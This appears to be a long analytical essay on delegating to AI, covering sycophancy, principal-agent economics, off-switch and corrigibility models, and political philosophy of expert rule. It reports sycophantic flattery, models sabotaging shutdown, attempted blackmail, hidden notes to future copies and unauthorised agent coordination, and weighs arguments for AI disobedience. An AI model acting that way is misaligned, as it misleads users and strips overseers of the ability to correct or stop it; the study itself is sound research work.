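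Users do seem to like being flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Saddam Hussein's ministers knew that they were flattering him, and he could at least have suspected it, but these users took the flattery for good advice.

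Sycophancy also undermines a conscientious reviewer. Suppose the system in the worked example drops its answer whenever she questions it. Her answer then stands in all 230 disagreements, including the 190 in which she is wrong, and the number of errors rises from 50 to 200. She would have no reason to suspect this, because the system would seem to agree with her each time.

Robin Hanson's advice that bosses hide their opinions also works for people using AI systems. A user can ask which of two plans is better without saying which one is hers, or ask for the strongest objections before revealing that she has already decided. This is easy, but she won't think of doing it unless she suspects flattery.

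## Does a more capable agent make delegation more dangerous?

A physician misled by a chatbot would have done better with one that made fewer mistakes, which seems a good reason to want more capable advisers. But Machiavelli saw a danger in them, since a servant able to govern well might also be able to take the state. In 2019 and 2020, an economist and several AI researchers used the economics of delegation to debate whether his worry applies to AI.

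### Paying for what you cannot see

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent. The agent has his own aims, and the principal cannot see everything he knows and does. Economists call what he gains from this an agency rent, which is the part of his reward that she could have kept if she could have seen everything.

Suppose a woman hires a manager for her shop, and he needs at least £100 a week to make working hard worth the effort. If he works hard, the shop has a good week 80% of the time, and if he doesn't, 40% of the time. If she could watch him, she would pay him £100 for working hard and nothing otherwise. She can't, so she offers a bonus for each good week. He has no savings, so she can't fine him for bad ones. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £250 to make up for £100 of effort. With a £250 bonus, he earns £200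 a week on average if he works hard, which is £100 more than she would pay if she could watch him. That extra £100 is called agency rent.

The rent depends on how clearly the results show whether he worked hard. If good weeks came 70% of the time with hard work and 50% without it, she would have to offer £500, and his rent would be £250. If hard work were worth only £150 to her, she wouldn't pay £200 for it, and both would lose because the manager would be idle. This kind of agency failure can happen even when the agent earns no rent. Competition could help her, because if several equally good candidates had savings, they would offer to pay for such a pleasant job, and she would get the rent back.

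The manager's intelligence doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation.

### The twelve-year-old monarch

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about yes-men, emphasized this point in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a catastrophe without any sudden takeover. Machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, because developers can try many approaches and keep what works. It is much worse at helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice. Christiano expected companies, police forces and advisers to get better at improving the figures used to judge them, while people gradually lost influence over where society was going. Some systems might also come to seek influence for themselves.

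Hanson took this to mean that agency rents and failures would grow until people were worse off than they would be without AI. He thought it more plausible that these losses grow in proportion to how much people do through agents, so that people who do twice as much lose about twice as much and still come out well ahead.

He listed the factors that economists have found make agents troublesome: hidden information and hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and fear of risk, agents with few substitutes, agents who can easily coordinate, and principals who can threaten extreme outcomes. But research on agency, he wrote, "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Most models assume that agents reason perfectly, and the agents in them usually earn modest rents.

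Hanson's example was a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing cleverer servants, or if all the candidates became cleverer. Hanson suspected the child would do better, and thought anyone who considers AI a special case should have to show why.

Christiano replied in the comments that the models also assume a principal who reasons perfectly, so she knows what the agent might try and hires him only if she expects to gain. If she were less clever than the agent, Christiano expected her losses to resemble those from hidden information, because she would have failed to work out much that she could have in principle. Hanson answered that only some information causes trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that cleverer agents don't obviously have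 more of it. He added that existing models with perfectly rational agents and principals who reason imperfectly don't produce huge extra rents, and asked for a concrete model that does.

Christiano also thought that Hanson's child would suffer if the king next door got much cleverer advisers. To keep up, the child would have to rely more and more on advisers whose work had become too complicated to follow. This seems right, even if the advisers are loyal. The child might prefer that neither kingdom had such advisers but still need them.

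### Real child monarchs

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, looked for actual cases of agents overpowering the rulers they served in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Edward V of England was twelve when his official protector deposed him, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish them for going too far. Hanson's optimism therefore depends on institutions or rivals punishing powerful AI systems in the same way.

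A reader objected that Armstrong had chosen cases that ended in disaster. It would be useful to compare how often advisers depose child rulers and adult rulers. Equal rates would be some evidence that a wider gap in judgement between ruler and adviser doesn't make things worse, but nobody in the discussion had the figures. Armstrong replied that he had used children only because Hanson had, and that he wanted an example of an agency problem that economists rarely consider.

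Even if child rulers lost power to their agents more often than adults did, the difference would be hard to interpret, because children also lack soldiers, allies and experience. Adults can lose power too, as the Guangxu Emperor did when Cixi confined him in his twenties. Richard III had armed men and a legal office, which probably mattered more than being cleverer than his nephew. These cases show that an agent can take everything from a principal, a possibility the usual models leave out, but they don't show that intelligence makes agents dangerous.

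Another reader suggested looking at the worst outcome rather than the average one. If more capable agents make successes better and failures more damaging, the average outcome may improve while the chance of a disaster rises. In that case, Hanson would be right about most delegation, but Christiano's worry would still be justified.

### What the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked several economists whether their models bear on the dispute, and concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that existing models offer little evidence for either side.

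They found only two papers that model a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Economists usually study the reverse, such as a firm that profits from its customers' mistakes. So Hanson was right that such models exist, but two papers are not much to rely on.

Most models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Suppose the shop manager discovers that he can enter next week's sales early and make a bad week look good. The £250 bonus then pays him for a bookkeeping trick that the owner never thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that anyone could write down a model that includes such tricks, but that few economists bother because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. The absence of these models from the journals is therefore no sign that the problem doesn't happen. A cleverer manager is more likely to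 find such tricks, so intelligence does matter here.

Another problem is that nearly all the models assume a court will enforce whatever the parties agree. Carlier and Davidson thought this assumption reasonable if the AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also argued that people would soon stop using AI systems once they found they could not enforce agreements with them. That seems too optimistic, because a firm may profit from unverified agents as long as other people bear some of the harm.

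The most important limitation may be that agency rents measure only what the agent gains from the job. If an agent saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, the shooting is not part of her rent. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his story did not require enormous rents. Ordinary rents collected by many AI systems would make those systems richer as a group. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Even without conflict, people would lose something, because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future". For example, if the economy grew tenfold and AI systems ended up controlling 60% of it, people would have four times as much as before but less than half of the influence.

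Hanson had read Christiano as predicting that people would become poorer, and Carlier and Davidson admitted that the original wording invited this reading. In a comment on their article, Hanson repeated that he had only said who should bear the burden of argument. He wrote that any theory can be accused of resting on unproven assumptions, and that real agency relations are already full of things principals don't know about. This is a fair warning against dismissing economics whenever it disagrees with you. But Carlier and Davidson objected more specifically that the models assume away the situation people fear from AI, in which a principal doesn't understand her agent and cannot enforce the bargain.

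One proposal is to study rulers killed by their own guards, on the grounds that these cases are closer to many AI scenarios than the usual models of firms are. Some theory about rulers and dangerous servants already existed.

### The vizier who knows when to switch sides

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler's choice of chief minister, or vizier. A plotter may later try to overthrow the ruler. The vizier sees some signs of how strong the plotter is, and a more competent vizier reads them more accurately. He then stays loyal or joins the plot. The plotter rewards a vizier who joins if the plot succeeds, and the ruler punishes him if it fails.

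A simplified version with invented numbers shows why competence matters. Suppose the vizier values keeping his post at 2, the plotter's reward at 10 and his own execution at −20. Let x be the chance, in his judgement, that the plot would succeed with his help. He joins if

10x − 20(1 − x) > 2

which means that x must be above about 73%.

Suppose 20 plotters out of 100 are strong enough to succeed with a vizier's help. A vizier who reads plotters correctly 90% of the time will recognise 18 of the strong ones and mistake 8 of the weak ones for strong, so he is right about 18 of the 26 who look strong to him, or 69%. That isn't enough for him to risk joining, so he always stays loyal. A vizier who is right 95% of the time recognises 19 strong plotters and mistakes only 4 weak ones, so he is right about 19 of 23, or 83%. That is enough for him to join the plotters who look strong, and the ruler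 falls to 19 plotters in every 100. The two viziers are equally greedy and equally afraid of death, so the second is more dangerous only because he is better at judging which plots would succeed with his help.

If a ruler is weak enough that half of all plotters would win, even a vizier who predicts the outcome correctly 75% of the time will join them. If only one plotter in 20 would win, the ruler can safely employ a vizier who is right 98% of the time. Weak rulers therefore have the most reason to hire mediocre viziers.

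The ruler could also pay more. To keep the 95% vizier loyal, he would have to make the post worth about 4.8, and to keep one who never misjudges a plotter, he would have to match the plotter's 10. This extra pay is a kind of agency rent that rises with the vizier's competence, so this comes close to the model that Hanson asked for. But it works only because the ruler must enforce the deal himself. He can execute a traitor only if he survives the plot, and once the danger has passed, no court can make him pay a loyal vizier what he promised.

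In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin wrote that Hitler replaced professional commanders with old Nazi Party colleagues in the last months of the war, and that members of Russia's election commission lacked basic mathematics and statistics. These examples fit the model but don't test it, since officials can be incompetent for many reasons.

A ruler who avoids competent servants because he fears betrayal can end up with servants who cannot correct him. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises what he stands to lose, so he cares even more about loyalty and less about competence. They connect this with disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, when subordinates who knew better had no chance to stop a bad decision. Saddam Hussein's precautions against a coup damaged his army in a similar way.

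In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Scott Gehlbach describes a newer model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. The vizier can now seize power himself instead of joining an outside plotter. If he succeeds, he becomes the ruler and must choose his own vizier. The ruler may also decide to have no vizier.

Gehlbach named the three results after historical regimes. A ruler so incompetent that he doubts he would win a contest for power may govern alone, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, because he would have to share more to prevent a coup than the help is worth. Most rulers who appoint someone choose a person who is neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin chose Molotov. Very competent rulers can appoint very competent deputies, as Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026),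 a list of conference papers, able agents are also more tempted to attempt a coup because, once in power, they would be better at preventing the next one.

This is still a theory, which the regimes illustrate but don't prove. It explains how competence can be fatal in some courts but harmless in others.

### Who enforces the bargain

Hanson's example covers both rich children and child kings, who are in very different positions. A rich twelve-year-old usually has trustees, and a court can remove one who steals, however weak the child is, so the child should probably want the cleverest trustee available. A twelve-year-old king has nobody above him, and his protector may command the soldiers. He should be more careful about choosing a clever protector, because if the protector turns on him, he has only his own strength to rely on. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and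 the Theory of Autocracy*, made the same point about economic theory. Economists take for granted who is the principal and who is the agent, but without a strong third party to back the principal, the agent may be able to take her place.

A court also needs somebody who can judge the agent's work. If the trustee's investments are too complicated for any auditor to follow, the child will have no evidence to bring, however powerful the court is. Competence is therefore dangerous when enforcement depends on the principal's own strength or judgement, and much less so when someone else can reliably enforce the agent's duties.

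People who use AI agents today are mostly in the rich child's position, since they live under working legal systems and an agent commands no soldiers. But the law was written for human agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, discussed two ways to adapt it. One is to make a registered person or company legally responsible for everything an agent does. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and if a user simply tells an agent to make $1 million, it is hard to say which of its actions he authorised. The other is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a company, in which case it would need assets that a court could seize. Either way, agents would need legal identities and reliable records, and Hadfield and Koh noted that the systems for providing these were still missing.

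In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubted that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Much of this worry is compatible with Hanson's argument, since he lists hidden information among the things that make agents troublesome. He also lists easy coordination, which OpenAI's agents achieved in July 2026 through an unauthorised message board. Someone can agree with Hanson that intelligence isn't the problem and still expect trouble from AI agents because they are opaque.

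### What people can do to an AI system but not to a minister

AI agents have one large advantage over the shop manager. The owner had to pay him a rent only because he disliked hard work. Hadfield and Koh pointed out that developers can, at least in principle, design an AI system's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. It also doesn't need a wage. Carlier and Davidson suggested that its equivalent of a rent would be computing power it used for its own purposes. A system that people switch off after each task has little chance to save any up.

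But developers cannot be sure what a system ends up aiming at. A reward specification, like a contract, cannot cover every case, and training can have odd side effects. Hadfield and Koh cited an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated matters, such as suggesting that a user with marital troubles hire a killer.

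There is little direct evidence on whether more capable systems make worse agents. In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson gave two OpenAI models a simple online shopping task and found that both sometimes overrode their principal's wishes. GPT-3.5, the less capable model, adjusted its behaviour more subtly to what the principal could see, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to what it had learned in training. This result doesn't support the idea that smarter agents exploit hidden information more, but it comes from one small task and models that are now obsolete.

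People can also investigate an AI system in ways that were impossible with a vizier. A developer can give a copy of the system the same case with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes, whereas a ruler could only ask his minister what he would have done. A developer can also apply a correction to every copy of a model, while dismissing a corrupt minister might have taught the others to hide their corruption better.

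Copying has drawbacks too. Competing agents keep rents down only if they really differ, and a second opinion from a copy adds little. Copies also share mistakes, which can affect a whole market at once. Hadfield and Koh mention the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that erased about $1 trillion in share value within 15 minutes.

An AI system is also easier to replace than a minister, who takes his knowledge with him when dismissed and may have allies who want him back. A company can return to an older version of a model, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. Replacement gets harder when a firm has built its work around one supplier's agent, or when its staff no longer know how to do the job themselves.

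Some systems have also behaved in ways that would interfere with correction. Hadfield and Koh described tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. In another test, Claude tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. The tests were artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use. But they show that developers cannot assume a system will passively accept retraining.

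The greatest advantage may be that people can stage temptations. If the ruler in the worked example secretly arranged one in eight of the promising plots himself, and the vizier couldn't tell which, even the 95% vizier would stay loyal, because the risk of execution would outweigh the plotter's reward. For a vizier who never misjudged a real plot, the ruler would have to stage more than a quarter of them. No ruler could do this often without his vizier finding out. A developer can run thousands of staged temptations, each on a fresh copy that remembers none of the others, and decline to release a system that gives in. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, whose work Hadfield and Koh cited, have studied how gaps in an AI system's memory could help people test whether it is aligned. These tests work only if the system can't tell them from real opportunities, and a more capable system will probably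 be better at telling them apart.

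## What if the overseer judges worse than the system?

Staging temptations for an AI system helps only if the people who run the tests can tell good conduct from bad. If they can't, or if the system judges better than they do, their corrections will introduce more errors than they fix, as the reviewer's did when she always overrode a more accurate system. A critic can accept that all agents err, that nobody can fully audit an AI system and that people defer to it, and still conclude that people should defer to it more.

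### A machine with a reason to wait

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't reach the goal while off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

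Their model has a human and a robot that is considering one action. The action's value to the human may be positive or negative, and the robot doesn't know which or how large it is. The robot aims to get her as much value as possible. It can act at once, giving her no chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

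In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the model's inventors. An AI assistant called Rob is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel and approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average (0.6 × 30).

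Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, asking her is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, even if it thinks a good outcome is much more likely. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. The robot benefits from the off switch because the human's decision to use it is evidence about what she wants, so it would gain nothing from a switch that tripped at random.

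The reason to wait gets weaker as the human makes more mistakes. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do and the toddler would hardly recognise a fault. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, the advantage of waiting is

variance × responsiveness − |average| × chance that she overrules it

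The average and variance describe the robot's estimate of the action's value. Responsiveness is how much the overseer's probability of approving increases as the true value rises. An unsure robot gains by consulting an overseer whose approval closely follows the value, but a robot that is nearly certain the action is good loses by consulting an erratic one, because most of her vetoes would be mistakes.

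In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, so designers can't solve this problem by making it doubt everything. Exaggerated doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the overseer wants only from her use of the switch. If it has another source, it may do better to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference then depends on what other information the robot can get, as well as on how accurate its beliefs are.

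### Disobeying a fallible human

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extended this to a series of orders. A human gives a robot orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot gradually learns from them what she values. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if she never errs. If she does err, a robot with a correct model of her will do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. The worse her orders are, the larger its eventual advantage, but the more slowly it learns, because bad orders are poor evidence of her values.

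This result supports the critic, but only for a robot with a correct model of the human. Suppose a dishwashing robot assumes that its owner cares only about speed and cost, when she also cares about noise. If she orders it to run the slow, quiet programme, it takes the order for a mistake and runs the fast one. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out something the human cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

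They suggested a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders or so and checks whether its model, given each order on its own, would have led it to obey. If the answer is often no, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until then.

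A human can also judge perfectly and still lack information. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that suits the system has a payoff of 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, with a payoff of −1, while new code crashes the old system, with a payoff of −5.

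If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The best arrangement therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, but only because the assistant can't tell her which code it has. If it could, she could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. People lose less by keeping the final say when a system can explain what it knows.

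### When a worse judge still helps

An overseer can be less accurate than the system and still improve the results. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. If the system acts unchecked, the average result is 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5). A perfect overseer would stop every bad action and get 0.9. Now suppose she errs in either direction with probability e, so she rejects that share of the good actions and approves that share of the bad ones. The average is then

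0.9(1 − e) − 0.5e = 0.9 − 1.4e

The system is right 90% of the time, but a check by an overseer who is right only 65% of the time still improves on letting it act unchecked. The overseer helps as long as her error rate, e, is below about 0.36.

If the bad outcome is −50, acting unchecked yields −4.1 and the overseer yields 0.9 − 5.9e. Nobody should let the system act alone in this case. But once e is above about 0.15, the result is negative even with the overseer, and it is better not to delegate at all. The same calculation for more reliable systems gives these limits:

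| System right | Bad outcome | Average if unchecked | Overseer helps if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 90% | −50 | −4.1 | 15% |
| 99% | −5 | 0.94 | 5% |
| 99% | −50 | 0.49 | 34% |
| 99.9% | −50 | 0.95 | 5% |

The critic is right about a system that improves while its work stays the same. If its accuracy rises from 90% to 99% at the lower stakes, the overseer must be almost perfect to be worth having. But people tend to give more important work to systems that have proved reliable. If mistakes become ten times rarer and each does ten times as much damage, the overseer can still help with an error rate of up to 34%, compared with 36% before.

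The kind of mistakes the overseer makes also matters. Suppose the bad outcome is −50, and a cautious overseer rejects 30% of the good actions but approves only 2% of the bad ones. She is wrong 27% of the time, far more often than the system, but the average outcome is still 0.53. Another overseer rejects only 5% of the good actions but approves half of the bad ones, because whatever misled the system misleads her too. She is wrong less than 10% of the time, but the average is −1.6. So comparing the overall accuracy of a system and its overseer isn't enough to decide whether to keep the overseer.

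### Checking the claim to know better

The worked example took the system's 90% as given. In practice somebody has to establish it, and a measured error rate can look better than the true one when reviewers miss the difficult mistakes. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill remarks that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, but that it is difficult to find out which of them is wiser. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can make up for other people's unreliability, but is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't leave them with much the same problem. People who can't tell a good decision from a bad one may also be unable to tell a reliable expert from an unreliable one.

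This reply is much weaker where results are quick and visible, since people can see that a chess program wins without understanding its moves. The reply is stronger for medical policy or military planning, where results take years and people dispute what caused them. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an overseer who can't observe how good the system's proposals are and a system that can't observe exactly what she wants. She lets harmful actions through if she steps in too rarely and wastes the system's abilities if she steps in too often.

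A system's record under supervision is partly its supervisors' work, because they caught some mistakes and kept it away from some tasks. The record also may not carry over to new conditions. A ruler whose vizier was loyal while the throne was secure would have learned little about what the vizier would do once it was threatened. Similarly, a system's record on routine cases is little guide to how it would handle unusual ones, even if it has no disloyal aims.

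A good record is even less reassuring when errors are rare but large. If each success gains 1 and each failure loses 50, acting unchecked is beneficial on average only if fewer than one action in 51 goes wrong. Being 95% confident of that would take about 150 independent trials without a failure. If the loss were a million times the gain, it would take about three million. Decisions that come up once a decade can't provide that many trials.

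A machine's confidence in its own judgement raises the same problem. Neth returned to the confident version of the hotel example, in which booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, and supposed that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or fooling herself. If this happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. However small the chance of a misleading answer, Rob won't ask if he is confident enough.

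This is fine if Rob's beliefs about Alice are sensible, but it can be terrible if they are strange. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify a machine's goals correctly in advance. Neth argues that they would instead have to specify its initial beliefs about human preferences correctly, which is presumably just as hard. He borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If a machine carried out that plan because it was wrongly sure people wouldn't mind, the mistake couldn't be undone.

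In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey (2017) tested what happens if a programming error causes the misplaced confidence. His robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its goals and treats the −50 as a large gain, so it takes the gamble and ignores an order to shut down. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain in the rest.

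When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human could get an average of 0.9, but the loss returned if the faulty robot could avoid the states where she was able to give the order. He argued that a shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed, so it can't depend on the machine having correct beliefs. This seems the best answer to the critic, because even a system that is almost always right needs a switch for the times when people are wrong to think it reliable.

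Some researchers are trying to design agents whose willingness to stop doesn't depend on their opinion of the human. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between options that last equally long. Such an agent would prefer a productive hour to a wasted hour, but would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. He proves that, under some further conditions, its choices would not depend on how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time. If so, even an overconfident agent would have little reason to resist shutdown, although developers would still have to train these preferences into it.

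### Mill's good despot

Other arguments for human control would survive even if someone proved that the system was more reliable. In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He granted for the sake of argument that such a ruler would make good laws and appoint the best people. But he noted that this would take an "all-seeing" monarch who could supervise every branch of government in every district, with only twenty-four hours in a day. An AI system that runs thousands of copies at once could come much closer to this than any king, so Mill's doubts about whether anyone could do the job carry less weight for AI.

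Mill's main objection to good despotism was its effect on the people ruled. Few people think hard about a question when their conclusions will have no effect. Under a good despot, some scholars and officials would stay competent in their own fields, but the public would lose its knowledge of public affairs and its interest in them. Mill thought people would also care less about their country if they could do nothing for it. He concluded that in a fairly advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it weakens people more. He wrote that the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius, whom they might otherwise have had the spirit to resist.

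A despot who noticed this problem might allow a free press and consult elected councils. Mill thought this would only postpone the difficulty, since public opinion would eventually turn against some policy. If the despot gave way, he would become a constitutional king, and if he didn't, he would have to suppress the opposition. Until then, people would know that he could take their freedom back. An AI system that consulted people but kept the final say would put them in the same position.

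Mill's historical evidence is thin. The Roman Empire in the west lasted more than four centuries after Augustus, and his portrayal of "Oriental" peoples as stagnant reflects Victorian prejudice more than history. His argument also concerns public life as a whole, so a company that lets an AI system match invoices doesn't turn anyone into a passive subject, but a government that let one set taxes and plan cities might. There is some modern evidence that people lose skills they hand over, such as the finding that programmers learned less when they had AI help.

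The comparison with Tiberius also depends partly on reliability, because people need the ability to govern themselves mainly in case the next ruler is worse. An AI system doesn't die, but companies replace their models often. A public that had stopped following the system's decisions might not notice a bad replacement.

Mill accepted one exception, temporary dictatorship in an emergency, but only if the dictator used the power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free.

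### Being right and being the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this gives those people authority, by which he means the moral power to require things of others. He calls the inference from knowing best to having the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy, and answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

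Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund needs a test other than consent. He asks whether a justification for power is acceptable to all reasonable points of view. These can include mistaken views, but not, for example, the view that one's own race should rule. Estlund argues that even if God spoke directly to the pope, this wouldn't justify forcing atheists to obey Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that God does so. Similarly, some patients could reasonably doubt that an AI system is the best judge of who should receive a kidney, even if it is.

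Estlund developed the point in a 2006 Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more say over policy. In *On Bosses*, Estlund granted that there can be legitimate bosses and that his question sometimes has a good answer. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. This objection has some force, since the test depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. Fabienne Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* avoids some of the difficulty by arguing that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable for complex political questions. But her argument would not apply to an AI system that had such expertise.

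Reliability still matters on Estlund's account. If fairness were enough, he points out, a coin toss would do as well as an election. People should respect a jury's verdict even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. So his argument doesn't support an overseer who does worse than chance. It also permits a good deal of delegation. An elected parliament could hand some decisions to an AI system, whose authority would then come from parliament and last only as long as parliament wanted. His objection hardly applies to a company whose owners have agreed to use an agent, except where the agent makes decisions about people who never agreed to it.

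### When the controllers are the danger

Some writers on AI safety think permanent human control is the greater danger. A system that always accepts correction obeys whoever holds the controls, and that person may be a tyrant. Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse or delay a decree or, like Frederick the Great's officials, ignore it. A ruler whose AI systems did all their work would need far fewer people, and the most ruthless people would have the strongest reason to seize the controls.

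This problem gets worse over time. If each change of government carried a 1% chance of bringing in a tyrant whom nobody could ever remove, the chance of getting one within 70 changes would be about 50%. On this view, building a good system once would be safer than taking that risk at every succession. A more moderate proposal is a system that accepts only the corrections its designers would have approved if they had been well informed. It would refuse to help a usurper, much as a good accountant refuses to falsify the books.

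Requiring complete obedience could also encourage manipulation. A system that must follow instructions but has aims of its own might best achieve them by influencing what people tell it to do. The people in charge would then feel in control while the system effectively chose its own orders. This concern is reasonable because AI systems are already persuasive in conversation, but it applies to any system that has bad aims and needs some human approval, whether or not it always obeys.

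Bad controllers are a real danger, as Acton would have recognised. But a system that decides which corrections are legitimate has the same problem as Carey's faulty robot. If its judgement is bad, it will reject the corrections it needs most, and its mistakes could be as permanent as a tyrant's. The 1% calculation also counts against this proposal, since people would presumably update or replace the system from time to time, and each new version could be the bad one. Courts, elections and dividing the controls among several people could reduce the risk of a tyrant.

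Refusing an order is also different from resisting a shutdown. A system could decline to help round up a ruler's opponents and still let people switch it off. If it refuses wrongly, its overseers lose its help with a legitimate task, which is usually much less harmful than being unable to stop it. Refusal wouldn't defeat a determined tyrant, who could switch the system off and train a more obedient one, but that would take time and the cooperation of people who know how to train it.

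## Making oversight grow with delegated power

People who can switch off an AI system still need to know when to do it. Proportional oversight is a rule meant to preserve their ability to tell. It requires that people give a system more power only as fast as their ability to check it grows. The rule doesn't specify how much checking is enough to begin with, but it keeps people from letting today's standard slip as they hand over more power.

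### What has to grow

To make oversight grow with delegated power, an organisation has to get better at detecting errors, judging them, stopping the system and reversing the damage. Suppose a firm's agents make 100 errors a month and the firm corrects 90 of them in time. If it gives the agents ten times as much work of the same kind, they make 1,000 errors. Ten times as many reviewers of the same quality would still correct 90% of them, leaving 100 uncorrected. To leave only 10, the firm has to correct 99%, unless the agents start making fewer errors. If all four abilities are equally reliable and each correction needs all of them, the reliability of each has to rise from about 97.4% to about 99.75%.

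Some of these abilities are easier to improve than others. A bank that lets an agent send payments can hold each one for a day. The delay gives anyone who spots a false invoice time to cancel the payment, though it doesn't help them spot it. Judgement is probably the hardest to improve, because it requires a person or system with enough knowledge.

### Debate

An obvious way to check more AI work is to use more AI. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed an approach called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

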